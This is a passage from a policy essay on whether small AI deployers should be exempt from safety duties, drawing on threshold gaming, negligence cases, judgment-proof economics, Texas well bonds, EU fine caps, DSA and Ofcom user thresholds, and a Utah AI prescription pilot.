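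Look-back periods deal with temporary changes in size. OSHA's test covers the previous 12 months, so an employer can't gain an exemption by dismissing a few people just before an inspection. It doesn't affect firms that stay small permanently, as most of the hog farms that avoided the rule did. The EU changes a firm's status only after it exceeds the limit for two consecutive accounting periods. This protects firms from losing their status over one unusual year, but it also gives a fast-growing chatbot company up to two years of relief that it no longer needs. A rule designed to prevent gaming would cover firms soon after they exceed the limit and wait longer to exempt them once they fall below it.

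A gradual phase-in can remove the incentive to stay below a threshold. Suppose each employee brings in €10,000 of profit and a duty costing €60,000 a year starts at 50 employees (invented figures again). A firm that hires its fiftieth employee is €50,000 worse off and only breaks even at 55. If the cost instead rose by €3,000 for each employee above 49 until it reached €60,000 at 69, each new employee would still add at least €7,000 to profit.

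Firms can't write a twentieth of a technical file, so that duty can't be phased in gradually as they grow. Legislators could introduce duties one at a time, with incident reporting for everyone, documentation at 20 employees and an outside audit at 100, but that replaces one large jump in cost with several smaller ones. Alternatively, they could apply the whole duty from the start and phase out a subsidy as firms grow. A voucher worth €57,000 to a firm with 50 employees, falling by €3,000 for each additional employee, would produce the same smooth increase in cost while every firm did the full work. The state would have to pay for the vouchers and extend them to firms with fewer than 50 employees if the duty covered those firms too.

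Using several criteria can make an exemption harder or easier to game, depending on how the law combines them. If exceeding any one limit ends the exemption, a firm has to stay under all of them, but if meeting one is enough, it can pick the easiest. The failed Colorado bill would have exempted firms with either few employees or low revenue, so a firm could have qualified by using contractors instead of employees.

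The hog rule's second criterion, conduct, is more useful. A farm with 750 to 2,499 hogs still falls under the federal rule if it discharges waste into public waters through a ditch or similar device. The authorities can also designate a farm of any size for regulation if they inspect it and find that it contributes significantly to pollution, though the very smallest farms must also be discharging directly. A similar power over AI deployers would let a regulator cover the companion firm after evidence of harm, whatever its headcount. But someone has to find that evidence, and regulators watch exempt firms least. Iowa's mid-sized farms were subject to the conduct criterion, and pollution downstream of them still rose.

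Yew and colleagues also propose remedies for gaming that doesn't involve firm size. They want the EU to clarify that adding a human or ordinary software on top of a system doesn't take it outside the Act, and to consider requiring independent assessors, since firms now largely classify their own systems. Each rule takes time to read and apply, so it adds to the fixed cost that the exemption was meant to relieve, which large companies with tax lawyers will handle more easily than a clinic will.

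### Does the small mid-cap category remove the cliff?

The EU created its small mid-cap category partly because firms lost all their concessions at once when they outgrew SME status. Under the amended AI Act, a provider now loses most of them only when it reaches 750 staff or exceeds the financial limits. An independent firm still loses the simplified versions of some quality management elements when it reaches 250 staff.

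Raising the exemption threshold reduces the incentive to stay small. Suppose losing the simplified form for technical documentation costs a firm €30,000 a year, and each employee still brings in €10,000 of profit.

| | Cliff at 250 staff | Cliff at 750 staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies at or above it | 43,420 | about 5,400 |
| Cost per employee of crossing it | €120 | €40 |
| Growth needed to recover the cost | 3 employees, or 1.2% | 3 employees, or 0.4% |

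Few companies would stay small to avoid a cost that 0.4% growth would recover. The relief also leaves the safety requirements in place, so a firm that did stay below 750 employees would avoid little more than some paperwork. The AI Act's threshold therefore gives firms much less reason to stay small than the one for hog farms, which determined whether a farm had to follow the stricter federal rules at all.

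Once Omnibus IV takes effect, the GDPR's higher exemption ceiling will add a separate increase in obligations at 1,000 staff. Each increase is small, and spacing them out roughly phases in the obligations as a firm grows.

The category would become more dangerous if legislators later used it to exempt firms entirely. If a duty started at 750 staff, almost every deployer would already be exempt, however many people it served, without having to stay just under the threshold, split up or hire contractors.

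## Liability, fines and firms that cannot pay

Two patients describe the same chest pain, one to the 40-person clinic group's assistant and the other to an identical assistant at a hospital chain with 20,000 staff. Both assistants rank the message as routine, and both patients have a heart attack at home. The case for giving small deployers the same duties as large ones starts from patients like these:

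1. A safety duty exists to protect the people a system could hurt.
2. A mistake hurts someone just as badly whether the firm that made it is large or small.
3. The injured person usually had no say in the firm's size and often didn't know it.
4. Size alone is therefore no reason to give that person less protection.

This conflicts with the cut-off formula for exemptions, which adds up harm across everyone a firm serves. Under the earlier invented figures, a clinic group with 10,000 messages a year would be exempt because it falls below the cut-off of about 17,000, although each of its patients runs the same risk as a patient of the larger group. An economist would say that the duty costs more than it saves for a group this small. A patient could reply that the group's size is a poor reason to give them less protection.

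The third premise is weaker when people know what they are choosing. Someone who signs up for a chatbot labelled as a two-person experiment has accepted some risk, but a patient with chest pain hasn't. The conclusion also leaves open how a firm provides protection, so it allows a shorter form for a small firm.

### Beginners and the standard of care

Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and courts usually make no allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third driving lesson in England failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking her instructor's kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although she was doing her best. Lord Denning, one of the judges, gave weight to her having insurance that could pay the damages.

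*Goldman v Hargrave*, an Australian case that reached the Privy Council in London in 1966, set a more lenient standard. Lightning set fire to a tall tree on Goldman's land. He cut it down and left it to burn out, but the wind rose and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council held that when a hazard arises on someone's land through no fault of their own, they must do only what is reasonable given their money and physical strength. Goldman still lost, because he could easily have put the fire out with water.

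A small deployer is much more like the learner driver, because it chose to put the system in front of the public, usually for profit, and could have waited until it was competent. *Goldman* fits better when the deployer didn't create the hazard, for example when a provider's update makes a hosted model worse overnight. A court might then expect less in the first few hours from a six-person firm than from a retailer with engineers on call. But even a small firm can usually switch off a chatbot as easily as the landowner in *Goldman* could have poured water on the felled tree.

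Legislators sometimes prefer the more forgiving approach, as Colorado did when it limited human review to what is commercially reasonable. These cases come from English and Australian law, and other legal systems may treat beginners differently.

### Why a poor firm takes too little care

Winning in court doesn't help an injured person if the firm has no money. In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American company, subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the firm never paid because it was worth $32 by then.

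The problem begins before the accident, as Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed. Suppose a firm with €200,000 in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million of harm. The expected harm is €100,000 a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only €2,000. If y is the firm's assets, h the harm, x its spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, then:

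cost to society = x + p(x) × h

cost to the firm = x + p(x) × (y or h, whichever is smaller)

Suppose the firm can choose between three levels of safety work (all figures in these examples are invented).

| Safety work | Cost a year | Chance of the accident | Cost to society | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1% | €100,000 | €2,000 |
| Basic test | €5,000 | 0.5% | €55,000 | €6,000 |
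| Full programme | €25,000 | 0.2% | €45,000 | €25,400 |

Doing nothing is cheapest for the firm, even though the full programme is best for society. The firm may also launch a product that nobody should offer. If the product earns €20,000 a year before safety costs, the firm gains €18,000 by launching it carelessly, while society loses €80,000. Society would still lose €25,000 if the firm ran the full programme.

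The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing, so it has a stronger reason to take that care. If courts required the full programme, firms with different assets would choose as follows.

| Firm's assets | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
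|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | none | none |
| €2 million | basic test | basic test |
| €5 million | basic test | full programme |
| €10 million | full programme | full programme |

When the harm is €10 million, a firm takes full care under the negligence rule once it has more than €4 million, but under strict liability only once it has about €6.7 million. Neither rule affects the poorest firm.

This gives the *Goldman* approach an argument that doesn't rely on sympathy. If the court demanded the full programme, a firm with €800,000 would do nothing, since compliance would cost it €25,000 and carelessness an expected €8,000. If the court demanded only the basic test, the firm would run it for €5,000 and halve the risk. But anyone it then injured would get no compensation, because the firm would have met its standard.

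Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on how its assets compare with the harm it could do, so headcount is a poor guide here too. A florist with €30,000 in the bank can pay for any order its chatbot gets wrong. The companion firm may have ten times as much and still be unable to compensate even one seriously injured user.

### Duties before harm, minimum assets and insurance

If the law requires the full programme before launch, the firm spends €25,000 and expected harm falls from €100,000 to €20,000, regardless of the firm's wealth. The firm with €10 million would have run the programme anyway, so the requirement adds little except the cost of proving that it did. Exempting small firms from such duties removes the duties from the firms that the threat of a lawsuit deters least. This supports duties for poor firms that are at least equal to those for rich firms, and heavier if fear of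 liability already makes rich firms careful.

Shavell notes two limits. The regulator must know which precautions to require. Also, a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms may enter the business.

Legislators can instead require a firm to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance, so that it has a financial stake in avoiding harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing 100 of harm, so the expected harm is 10. A third of people would gain 15 from the activity and should take part, while the rest would gain 5 and should not.

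The best threshold for a minimum-asset rule is 50. Anyone with less than that expects to pay under 5 in damages, so people who gain only 5 would take part even though the expected harm is 10. But the rule also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory full insurance costs 10, the same as the expected harm, so people who gain 5 won't buy it. Those who gain 15 can take part with assets of only 10.

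Whether insurance also makes firms careful depends on what insurers can observe. In the earlier euro example, an insurer that could check the firm's safety work would charge a fair premium of €100,000 for no safety work, €50,000 for the basic test and €20,000 for the full programme. The firm would choose the full programme because it had the lowest total cost. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same whatever the firm did, and a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to do any safety work. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than a minimum-asset rule, which at least doesn't make qualifying firms less careful.

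An insurer could check some of the care a small AI deployer takes. It could run the before-and-after tests on a fine-tuned model itself for a few hundred euros and limit its cover to the version it tested. Checking whether anyone at the companion firm reads users' complaints would be harder.

A third possibility is to extend liability to a richer business partner, such as the provider of a hosted model. Shavell finds that this works best when the partner can see how careful the small firm is and require it to take more care. A hosted provider can do this to some extent, but a developer whose weights the firm downloaded cannot.

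### Texas oil wells

The best evidence that making small firms pay changes their behaviour comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its owner should plug it, or seal it to prevent leaks. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state is left with an orphan well. A 2001 Texas law required every producer to post a bond, a guarantee that the state can draw on if the firm doesn't clean up. Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003.

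In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied the change using Texas's records. The regulator assigned each firm its renewal month, so firms couldn't choose when the rule began to apply to them. The table uses estimates from the paper's online appendix.

| Size of producer | Left the industry in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
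| Second | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

After the rule took effect, departing firms also abandoned fewer wells, about three a month in total compared with about 16 before. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and blowouts, in which the pressure in a well gets out of control, fell by 69%. Production by the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

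The improvement came partly from better practice and partly from a change in which firms were drilling. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, small drillers' violations fell while large drillers' barely changed, and the small firms with the worst records left. It adds that the price of cover depended on a driller's finances and safety record. Texas therefore came close to Shavell's favourable case, in which insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones.

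The blowout result is the least secure. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the figure covers the whole state and doesn't show that small drillers caused the fall. He also dates the change from June 2001, when the law passed, months before any firm had to comply. The estimated fall is 51% with Louisiana as a comparison. The estimates for firms leaving the industry and for orphan wells are more robust to the same comparison.

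A bond also has to be large enough. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The smallest fifth of Texas producers in Boomhower's data took in less than about $27,000 a year, so plugging one well could cost them more than a year's revenue. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that companies with tiny bonds have little reason to plug wells and recover the money, and go bankrupt instead.

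Old wells also tend to pass to firms that are less able to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American wells with low revenue were especially likely to change hands and to go to firms with lower revenue. After a transfer, they produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. A large company could similarly hand a risky chatbot to a small contractor, which would serve the same users but have much less money to pay for any harm.

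### Small firms in hazardous work, and polluting subsidiaries

If small firms can escape liability, stricter liability should shift dangerous work to them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this with regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards such as carcinogen exposure, where disease appears so long afterwards that the firm responsible may no longer exist. In a later book chapter, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations into risky sectors, and suggest that large firms were shedding dangerous tasks.

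The pattern fits the theory, but the number of new firms doesn't show why they started. Stricter liability can change prices and costs in ways that attract honest newcomers, and large companies subcontract for many other reasons. The study also can't show that the new firms hurt more workers than the old ones would have.

Alberini and Austin studied how strict liability laws affected spills. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of US states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste rose from 27 to 40. At first the laws didn't seem to make spills less severe. But states with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, and once the analysis accounted for that, the laws did appear to reduce severity. Alberini and Austin also found signs that risky production was moving to small firms partly sheltered from the law, but they only had totals for each state, so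 they couldn't follow a task from one company to another.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides the cleanest test of whether protection from liability makes a company less careful. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little there. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants in those areas with plants elsewhere, using a sample that covered 6,953 parent companies.

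Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, while output and employment showed no clear change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

These were plants within corporate groups, and the effect was strongest where the parent was a listed company, so the study provides little evidence about independent small firms. The increase was 5–9%, so most of these plants' care probably had other causes, such as regulation or reputation. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Akey and Appel describe cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Assarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy,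 and the EPA recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed.

### Fines that fall with size

Fines could make up for weak liability, but regulators often reduce them for small firms. OSHA used to cut penalties by 70% for employers with up to 10 workers and by 60% for those with 11 to 25. In July 2025 it extended the 70% reduction to employers with up to 25 workers so that they would have more money to fix hazards. The maximum penalty for a serious violation that year was $16,550. For a firm with 20 workers, the change lowered the maximum from $6,620 to $4,965.

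The smaller fine can still be a heavier burden. It comes to about $248 a worker at the 20-person firm, compared with about $55 a worker at a 300-person firm that pays the full fine. Because the workers are the people at risk, the small firm also pays more for each person it endangers.

The AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and at €35 million or 7% for banned practices. The higher figure applies to large firms and the lower one to SMEs. In July 2026 the European Union extended the lower figure to small mid-caps for most breaches and for giving authorities false information, but not for banned practices. The table adds a small mid-cap with 600 staff and uses an assumed €2 billion in sales for the retailer.

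| | Companion firm | Small mid-cap | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €2.4 million | €120 million | €2 billion |
| Maximum for most breaches | €72,000 | €3.6 million | €60 million |
| Same, per person reached | under 4 cents | – | €240 |
| Maximum for a banned practice | €168,000 | €35 million | €140 million |

Before July, the small mid-cap faced fines of up to €15 million for most breaches. Its maximum fine for banned practices has not changed, so a growing firm still faces a steep jump. An SME with €50 million in sales risks a fine of at most €3.5 million for a banned practice, but up to €35 million once it has grown into a small mid-cap.

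The companion firm and the retailer face the same maximum fine as a share of sales, which seems fair to the firms. But it deters the companion firm much less relative to the people it could harm. If complying with a duty cost the firm €60,000 a year, compliance would be cheaper than risking even the maximum fine of €72,000 only if the yearly chance of a fine exceeded 83%. National authorities must also consider a small firm's economic viability when they impose penalties. On a literal reading, an SME with no sales in the previous year can't be fined at all.

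Authorities can use other measures, such as ordering the chatbot off the market, which would threaten all of the firm's revenue. The July amendment also helps small deployers by exposing upstream companies to fines if they withhold the information and technical access that the Act requires them to give a firm building a high-risk system.

### What small firms can say in reply

Shavell's model counts only assets, but the owners of a small firm may also lose their livelihood. Suppose the firm with €200,000 would also earn its founders €1.5 million over the coming years. They would then stand to lose €1.7 million, which makes the basic test worth running but not the full programme. Friehe (2007) shows that under strict liability, people who dislike risk may take more care when they can't cover the harm than when they can. RAND found that small workplaces had the lowest death rates when they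 belonged to the smallest firms, which fits this argument. But a start-up that will run out of money within a year unless it grows has little expected income to lose.

Shavell also accepts that minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance tend to do more harm than good when the only people at risk are the firm's customers. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or avoid it, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer. This is a fair defence for a firm selling software to experts who test it themselves. It doesn't help the companion firm much, because its users can't see how the model behaves with someone in crisis, and most of them pay nothing.

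Insurance may also be hard to get. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a firm's ordinary liability policy may no longer cover its chatbot. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling specialist AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and thousands of small firms may use the same base model, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

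Pollution insurance shows how quickly a market can shrink. In 1983, at least a dozen American insurers offered it, and a pool of more than 40 others shared the risk. By the end of 1984, only about eight were left worldwide, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*. Most of them covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two would insure high-risk sites such as chemical plants. If AI insurance followed the same pattern, the florist might find cover easily and the clinic group might find none.

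Bonds and asset requirements keep out safe firms along with unsafe ones. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that Texas oil and gas groups have argued that higher bonds would put too much financial pressure on small producers. A rule that a triage provider must have €2 million in assets would exclude a careful clinic group with €500,000 and admit a careless company with €3 million. Compulsory insurance is fairer to the clinic group if an insurer will test the group's assistant and base the premium on the results. If no insurer will, the requirement amounts to a ban. To keep the group in business, a legislator would then have to accept a lower level of cover, which might leave some patients partly uncompensated, or set up a public fund to compensate patients.

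## Duties tied to exposure and risk instead of firm size

Asset requirements and insurance sort deployers by their ability to pay. Legislators could instead sort them by risk, measured by the number of people a system reaches, the kind of decision it makes or its record so far. These measures are more closely related to harm than headcount is, but they cost more to collect, and some aren't available until the public is already using the system.

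### What a threshold is for

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California's governor asked three academics and policy experts for advice on regulating generative AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which defines a threshold as a simple rule under which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives firms above that value more scrutiny.

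Thresholds have two purposes. Some spare firms that would struggle to comply, as when US wage law excuses businesses with under $500,000 in yearly sales from keeping certain records. Others direct a regulator's attention to the few firms that could do the most damage, such as US banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to settle the purpose before picking a measure to match. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to protect start-ups, but they recommend measuring impact if the aim is to prevent large-scale harm.

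| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When a firm knows its figure | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm (staff, revenue) | OSHA partly exempts employers with up to 10 workers from keeping injury logs | before launch | ignores how many people the product reaches |
| The cost of building the model (usually computing power) | clean air permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons a year | before training | ignores how firms use the model |
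| The model itself (test results) | a limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | after training | experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact (number of users, type of use) | the EU's tier for platforms with 45 million users | number of users only after launch | nobody may be counting the users of a downloaded model |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against basing obligations on the usual measures of firm size. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a very influential model with a small organisation, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A size threshold can also catch an enormous company in another industry that is only trying out AI. They wrote about companies that train general-purpose models, but their argument applies even more strongly to deployers, because deployers need even fewer staff.

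Basing duties on exposure or risk instead of firm size helps little if nobody can check how firms apply the measure. New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, but each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Wright and others, who found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking the law or weren't covered by it.

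The companion firm has no users on launch day, so a requirement to test before launch can't depend on how many it has. A regulator could ask for a forecast, but founders are bad at forecasting and would have a reason to guess low. The regulator could instead let any firm serve up to, say, 10,000 people without the test and require a pass before the firm takes on more, since a software company can easily cap its sign-ups. A requirement based on the type of use is simpler to apply, because the clinic group knows before launch that its assistant will rank patients.

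### Several measures at once

Raman and colleagues think that no single threshold can identify the systems most likely to treat people unfairly. A basic statistical formula can discriminate badly if a bank uses it to refuse loans, and a program that needs very little computing power may deserve intense scrutiny if it allocates organs for transplant. They suggest four dimensions:

- severity, which depends on the decisions the system influences;
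- voluntariness, or whether people can avoid the system or contest what it does;
- scale, or how widely firms use it;
- distribution, or which groups bear the harm.

The triage assistant could cause severe harm, and a patient with only one clinic nearby can't easily avoid using it. The companion firm's users chose its chatbot, but there are two million of them, and the worst harm would probably fall on people who are lonely or unwell. The retailer's chatbot also reaches many people, but a wrong refund is easy to correct.

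Legislators could put this into practice by setting a different user threshold for each class of use. For example, duties could start at 10,000 people a year for medical uses, 100,000 for companionship and a million for routine customer service. These thresholds would cover the clinic group and the companion firm but not the retailer, the same result as the earlier cut-off formula. However, there would be more disputes about which class a product belongs to, and firms would have to pay someone to work that out, as they do under the GDPR's exception for high-risk processing.

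Raman and colleagues would make expectations rise with both the potential harm and the firm's resources. For the retailer and the florist, the two criteria are easy to reconcile. They conflict for the companion firm, because its reach justifies thorough testing but its staff of six justifies lighter demands. A legislator who adopts both criteria still has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

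Whichever measures they choose, legislators should be open about why they leave firms out. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) accept that a law may limit its duties to large companies to spare small ones or save enforcement resources, but this policy choice doesn't mean the excluded firms are harmless. They criticise the EU AI Act for confusing the choice of whom to regulate with the question of who poses a risk. Because the Act ties systemic risk to the "most advanced" models, a model can lose that status when a rival releases a better one, even though its own risks haven't changed. They think the EU's earlier law on online platforms, which counts users, does a better job.

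### The EU's 45-million-user tier

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 to regulate online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest tier starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services in this tier must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits and pay the European Commission a yearly supervision fee.

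The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), also exempts platforms run by micro or small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff, from several duties, such as running an internal complaints system. They keep the exemption for 12 months after they outgrow the category. But if the Commission designates a platform as very large, the exemption ends at once, however few people work there. Exempt platforms must also, when asked, tell the authorities how many users they have, and the authorities can ask a fast-growing service to report more often.

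So the Act exempts firms with few staff but withdraws the exemption if they reach enough users. This combination suits software well, but the user threshold is very high. A platform with six staff and 44 million European users would keep its exemption, and Instagram would have kept it at the time of its sale to Facebook. The companion firm's two million users are less than 5% of the threshold.

The EU set its threshold at 45 million users because it was worried about effects on society as a whole, such as interference in elections. A law meant to prevent harm to individual users would need a much lower threshold, and supervision would then cost more per person protected. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), supervising the designated services cost €42.6 million in 2025, or about €1.8 million for each of the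 24 services designated by the end of the year. That average works out to four cents a user for a service with 45 million users and 89 cents for one with two million. The total includes shared databases and IT systems, so an extra service would probably cost less than the average. Even so, a regulator couldn't supervise thousands of AI deployers this closely.

Chatbots also fit the Act awkwardly. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission relied on ChatGPT's own declared figure of 159.1 million users, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this counts only people who used its search function. A companion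 chatbot that neither searches the web nor publishes its users' content would probably fall outside the Act's definitions of a search engine and a platform, even with 100 million users.

### How to count a user

Under the Digital Services Act, a user is anyone who sees or hears content on a service during the month, whether or not they have an account or buy anything. Where possible, a platform should count someone only once if they use both its website and its app. But the Act doesn't require platforms to track people for this purpose, since an exact count would need more surveillance than the law is meant to encourage.

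The case of Zalando, a German online fashion shop, shows how much a platform's user count depends on who is defined as a user. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act. It estimated from those sellers' share of its sales that about 30 million people used the platform each month, while the Commission counted all 83 million of the shop's visitors. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) reports that the court sided with the Commission because Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, partly because some product pages looked the same whoever the seller was. The Commission could therefore assume that all of them had.

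Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the law was applied unevenly because there was no common counting method. It appealed and planned to argue that the definition of a user was "severely flawed", according to Brandstätter (2025).

The Commission has also had trouble with its own counts. It divides its supervision fee among companies partly by number of users. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission relied on estimates from two market research firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, for the 2023 fees. The court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* reports that the court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay, but ruled that the counting method was so important that the Commission should have set it out in a separate legal act.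 Eleven cases about the fees were pending by the end of March 2026. In the newest ones, the companies object to both the user figures and the way the Commission calculates profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

These disputes are a smaller problem for user thresholds than they seem, because most firms are far from the threshold and a rough count is enough for them. The choice between Zalando's two figures decided the case because they lie on either side of 45 million. With a threshold of 100,000, the companion firm would be covered even if it had overcounted its users tenfold.

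For many chatbots, regulators would also have a better source of usage data than market research. A company that hosts a model bills each deployer for the text the model processes, so its records show roughly how heavily people use each product. The bills don't count users, but regulators could easily catch a firm that claimed 5,000 users while paying for 200 million conversations a year. No such records would exist for a firm that had downloaded the model's weights.

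The delay is harder to fix. Suppose an app grows by 20% a month. When its six-month average reaches the threshold, its current user count is already about 1.5 times the threshold. Designated services then get four months to comply, by which time the app's user count is about three times the threshold. Leaving the tier takes even longer, because the Commission ends a designation only after a service has stayed below the threshold for a year. This makes it hard to escape the duties by briefly shedding users.

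### Small but risky services in Britain

Thresholds based on user numbers miss services that do severe harm to a few people, a problem long debated in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users share content with each other. *Categorisation research and advice*, by the communications regulator Ofcom, explains that all of these services must protect people from illegal content and, where relevant, protect children from other harmful material. Ofcom also puts a small proportion of services into categories with extra duties. Category 1 services have the most duties and must, for example, give adults tools to avoid legal content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

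While the Online Safety Act was still a bill, the House of Lords changed it so that ministers could put a service in Category 1 because of its features alone. Supporters had small suicide forums in mind. But ministers later followed Ofcom's advice and required a large audience as well. A service enters Category 1 if it has 34 million UK users and an algorithm that recommends content, or 7 million if users can also forward or share what they see. Charities including Samaritans objected because the forums that worried them most had far too few users to qualify.

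Ministers had a legal reason for their choice. The Act required them to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads, and it spreads furthest on big services. The charities were worried about how dangerous a forum is to each person who visits it, which the number of users doesn't measure.

The same thresholds could also catch a service that few people consider dangerous. The Wikimedia Foundation challenged the thresholds in court because it feared that Wikipedia would be placed in Category 1. It lost in August 2025, but the case delayed Ofcom's decisions by about a year, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Ofcom published its list on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*).

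The small forums are not on Ofcom's list. In its answers to common questions, Ofcom says that it can't list a service with too few UK users but can still act against one under the duties that apply to every service. *Small but risky services under the Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, reports that Ofcom is giving such services priority. Fieldfisher gives fewer than 49 employees as an example of "small", while the official categories depend on the number of users, so a service can be small by one measure and large by the other. Ofcom's first investigation of an individual service under the Act, opened in April 2025, was into a suicide forum.

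This answers part of the charities' complaint. If a forum's owners want harmful content on it, making them write transparency reports would achieve little, and enforcing the basic rules would do more. But the basic rules don't require a small forum to shield adults from legal but distressing content.

The companion firm would be in the same position under a similar law for AI. Even if all its users were British, it would have fewer than 3 million, the lowest threshold for any category. Its users' safety would therefore depend entirely on the basic duties, and if those didn't include testing a fine-tuned model, nobody would have to test it.

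Britain also keeps a watch list of services approaching Category 1. One criterion is having 75% of the required users (UK government, 2024). The list takes little effort to maintain and warns firms and regulators in advance, but the warning may be short. An app growing by 20% a month would go from 75% of the threshold to 100% in less than two months.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Supervision can also depend on how much experience a firm has with its system. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then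 checks a weekly sample. This schedule would be the same for a company of any size.

The early checks are affordable. If each takes five minutes, 500 checks take about 42 hours and cost €2,500 at €60 an hour. They also avoid the timing problem with user thresholds, because supervision is strictest at the start, when nobody knows how well the system works.

Whether 500 checks are enough depends on the harm. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. After 500 without a mistake, that bound falls to 0.6%. That may well be enough for a skin cream, where most mistakes would mean irritation or a treatment that doesn't work. But a failure that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of turning up among the first 500.

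The same schedule gives strange results for other products. The clinic group would reach 500 messages in about three days, but only about five of them would be emergencies. A schedule for triage should count emergencies, and the group would need about six months to see 300. The companion firm, with 200 million conversations a year, would reach 500 in under 90 seconds, so regulators would have to add a minimum period or make the number of checks grow with use.

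Three other details matter a great deal:

- Whether supervision loosens automatically. A firm can reach 500 prescriptions with a poor record, so the regulator should relax the checks only if the reviewers found few mistakes.
- What happens after an update. A firm that retrains its model should repeat at least some of the early checks.
- How large the weekly sample is. Checking 50 decisions gives about as good an estimate of the error rate at a large firm as at a small one, but the same error rate hurts more people at the large firm, which is a reason to make it check more.

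Reviewers can also get careless. A physician who has approved 99 sensible prescriptions may only glance at the next. The pilot is two months old, so it is too early to know whether its stages catch serious mistakes.

### Help in place of exemption

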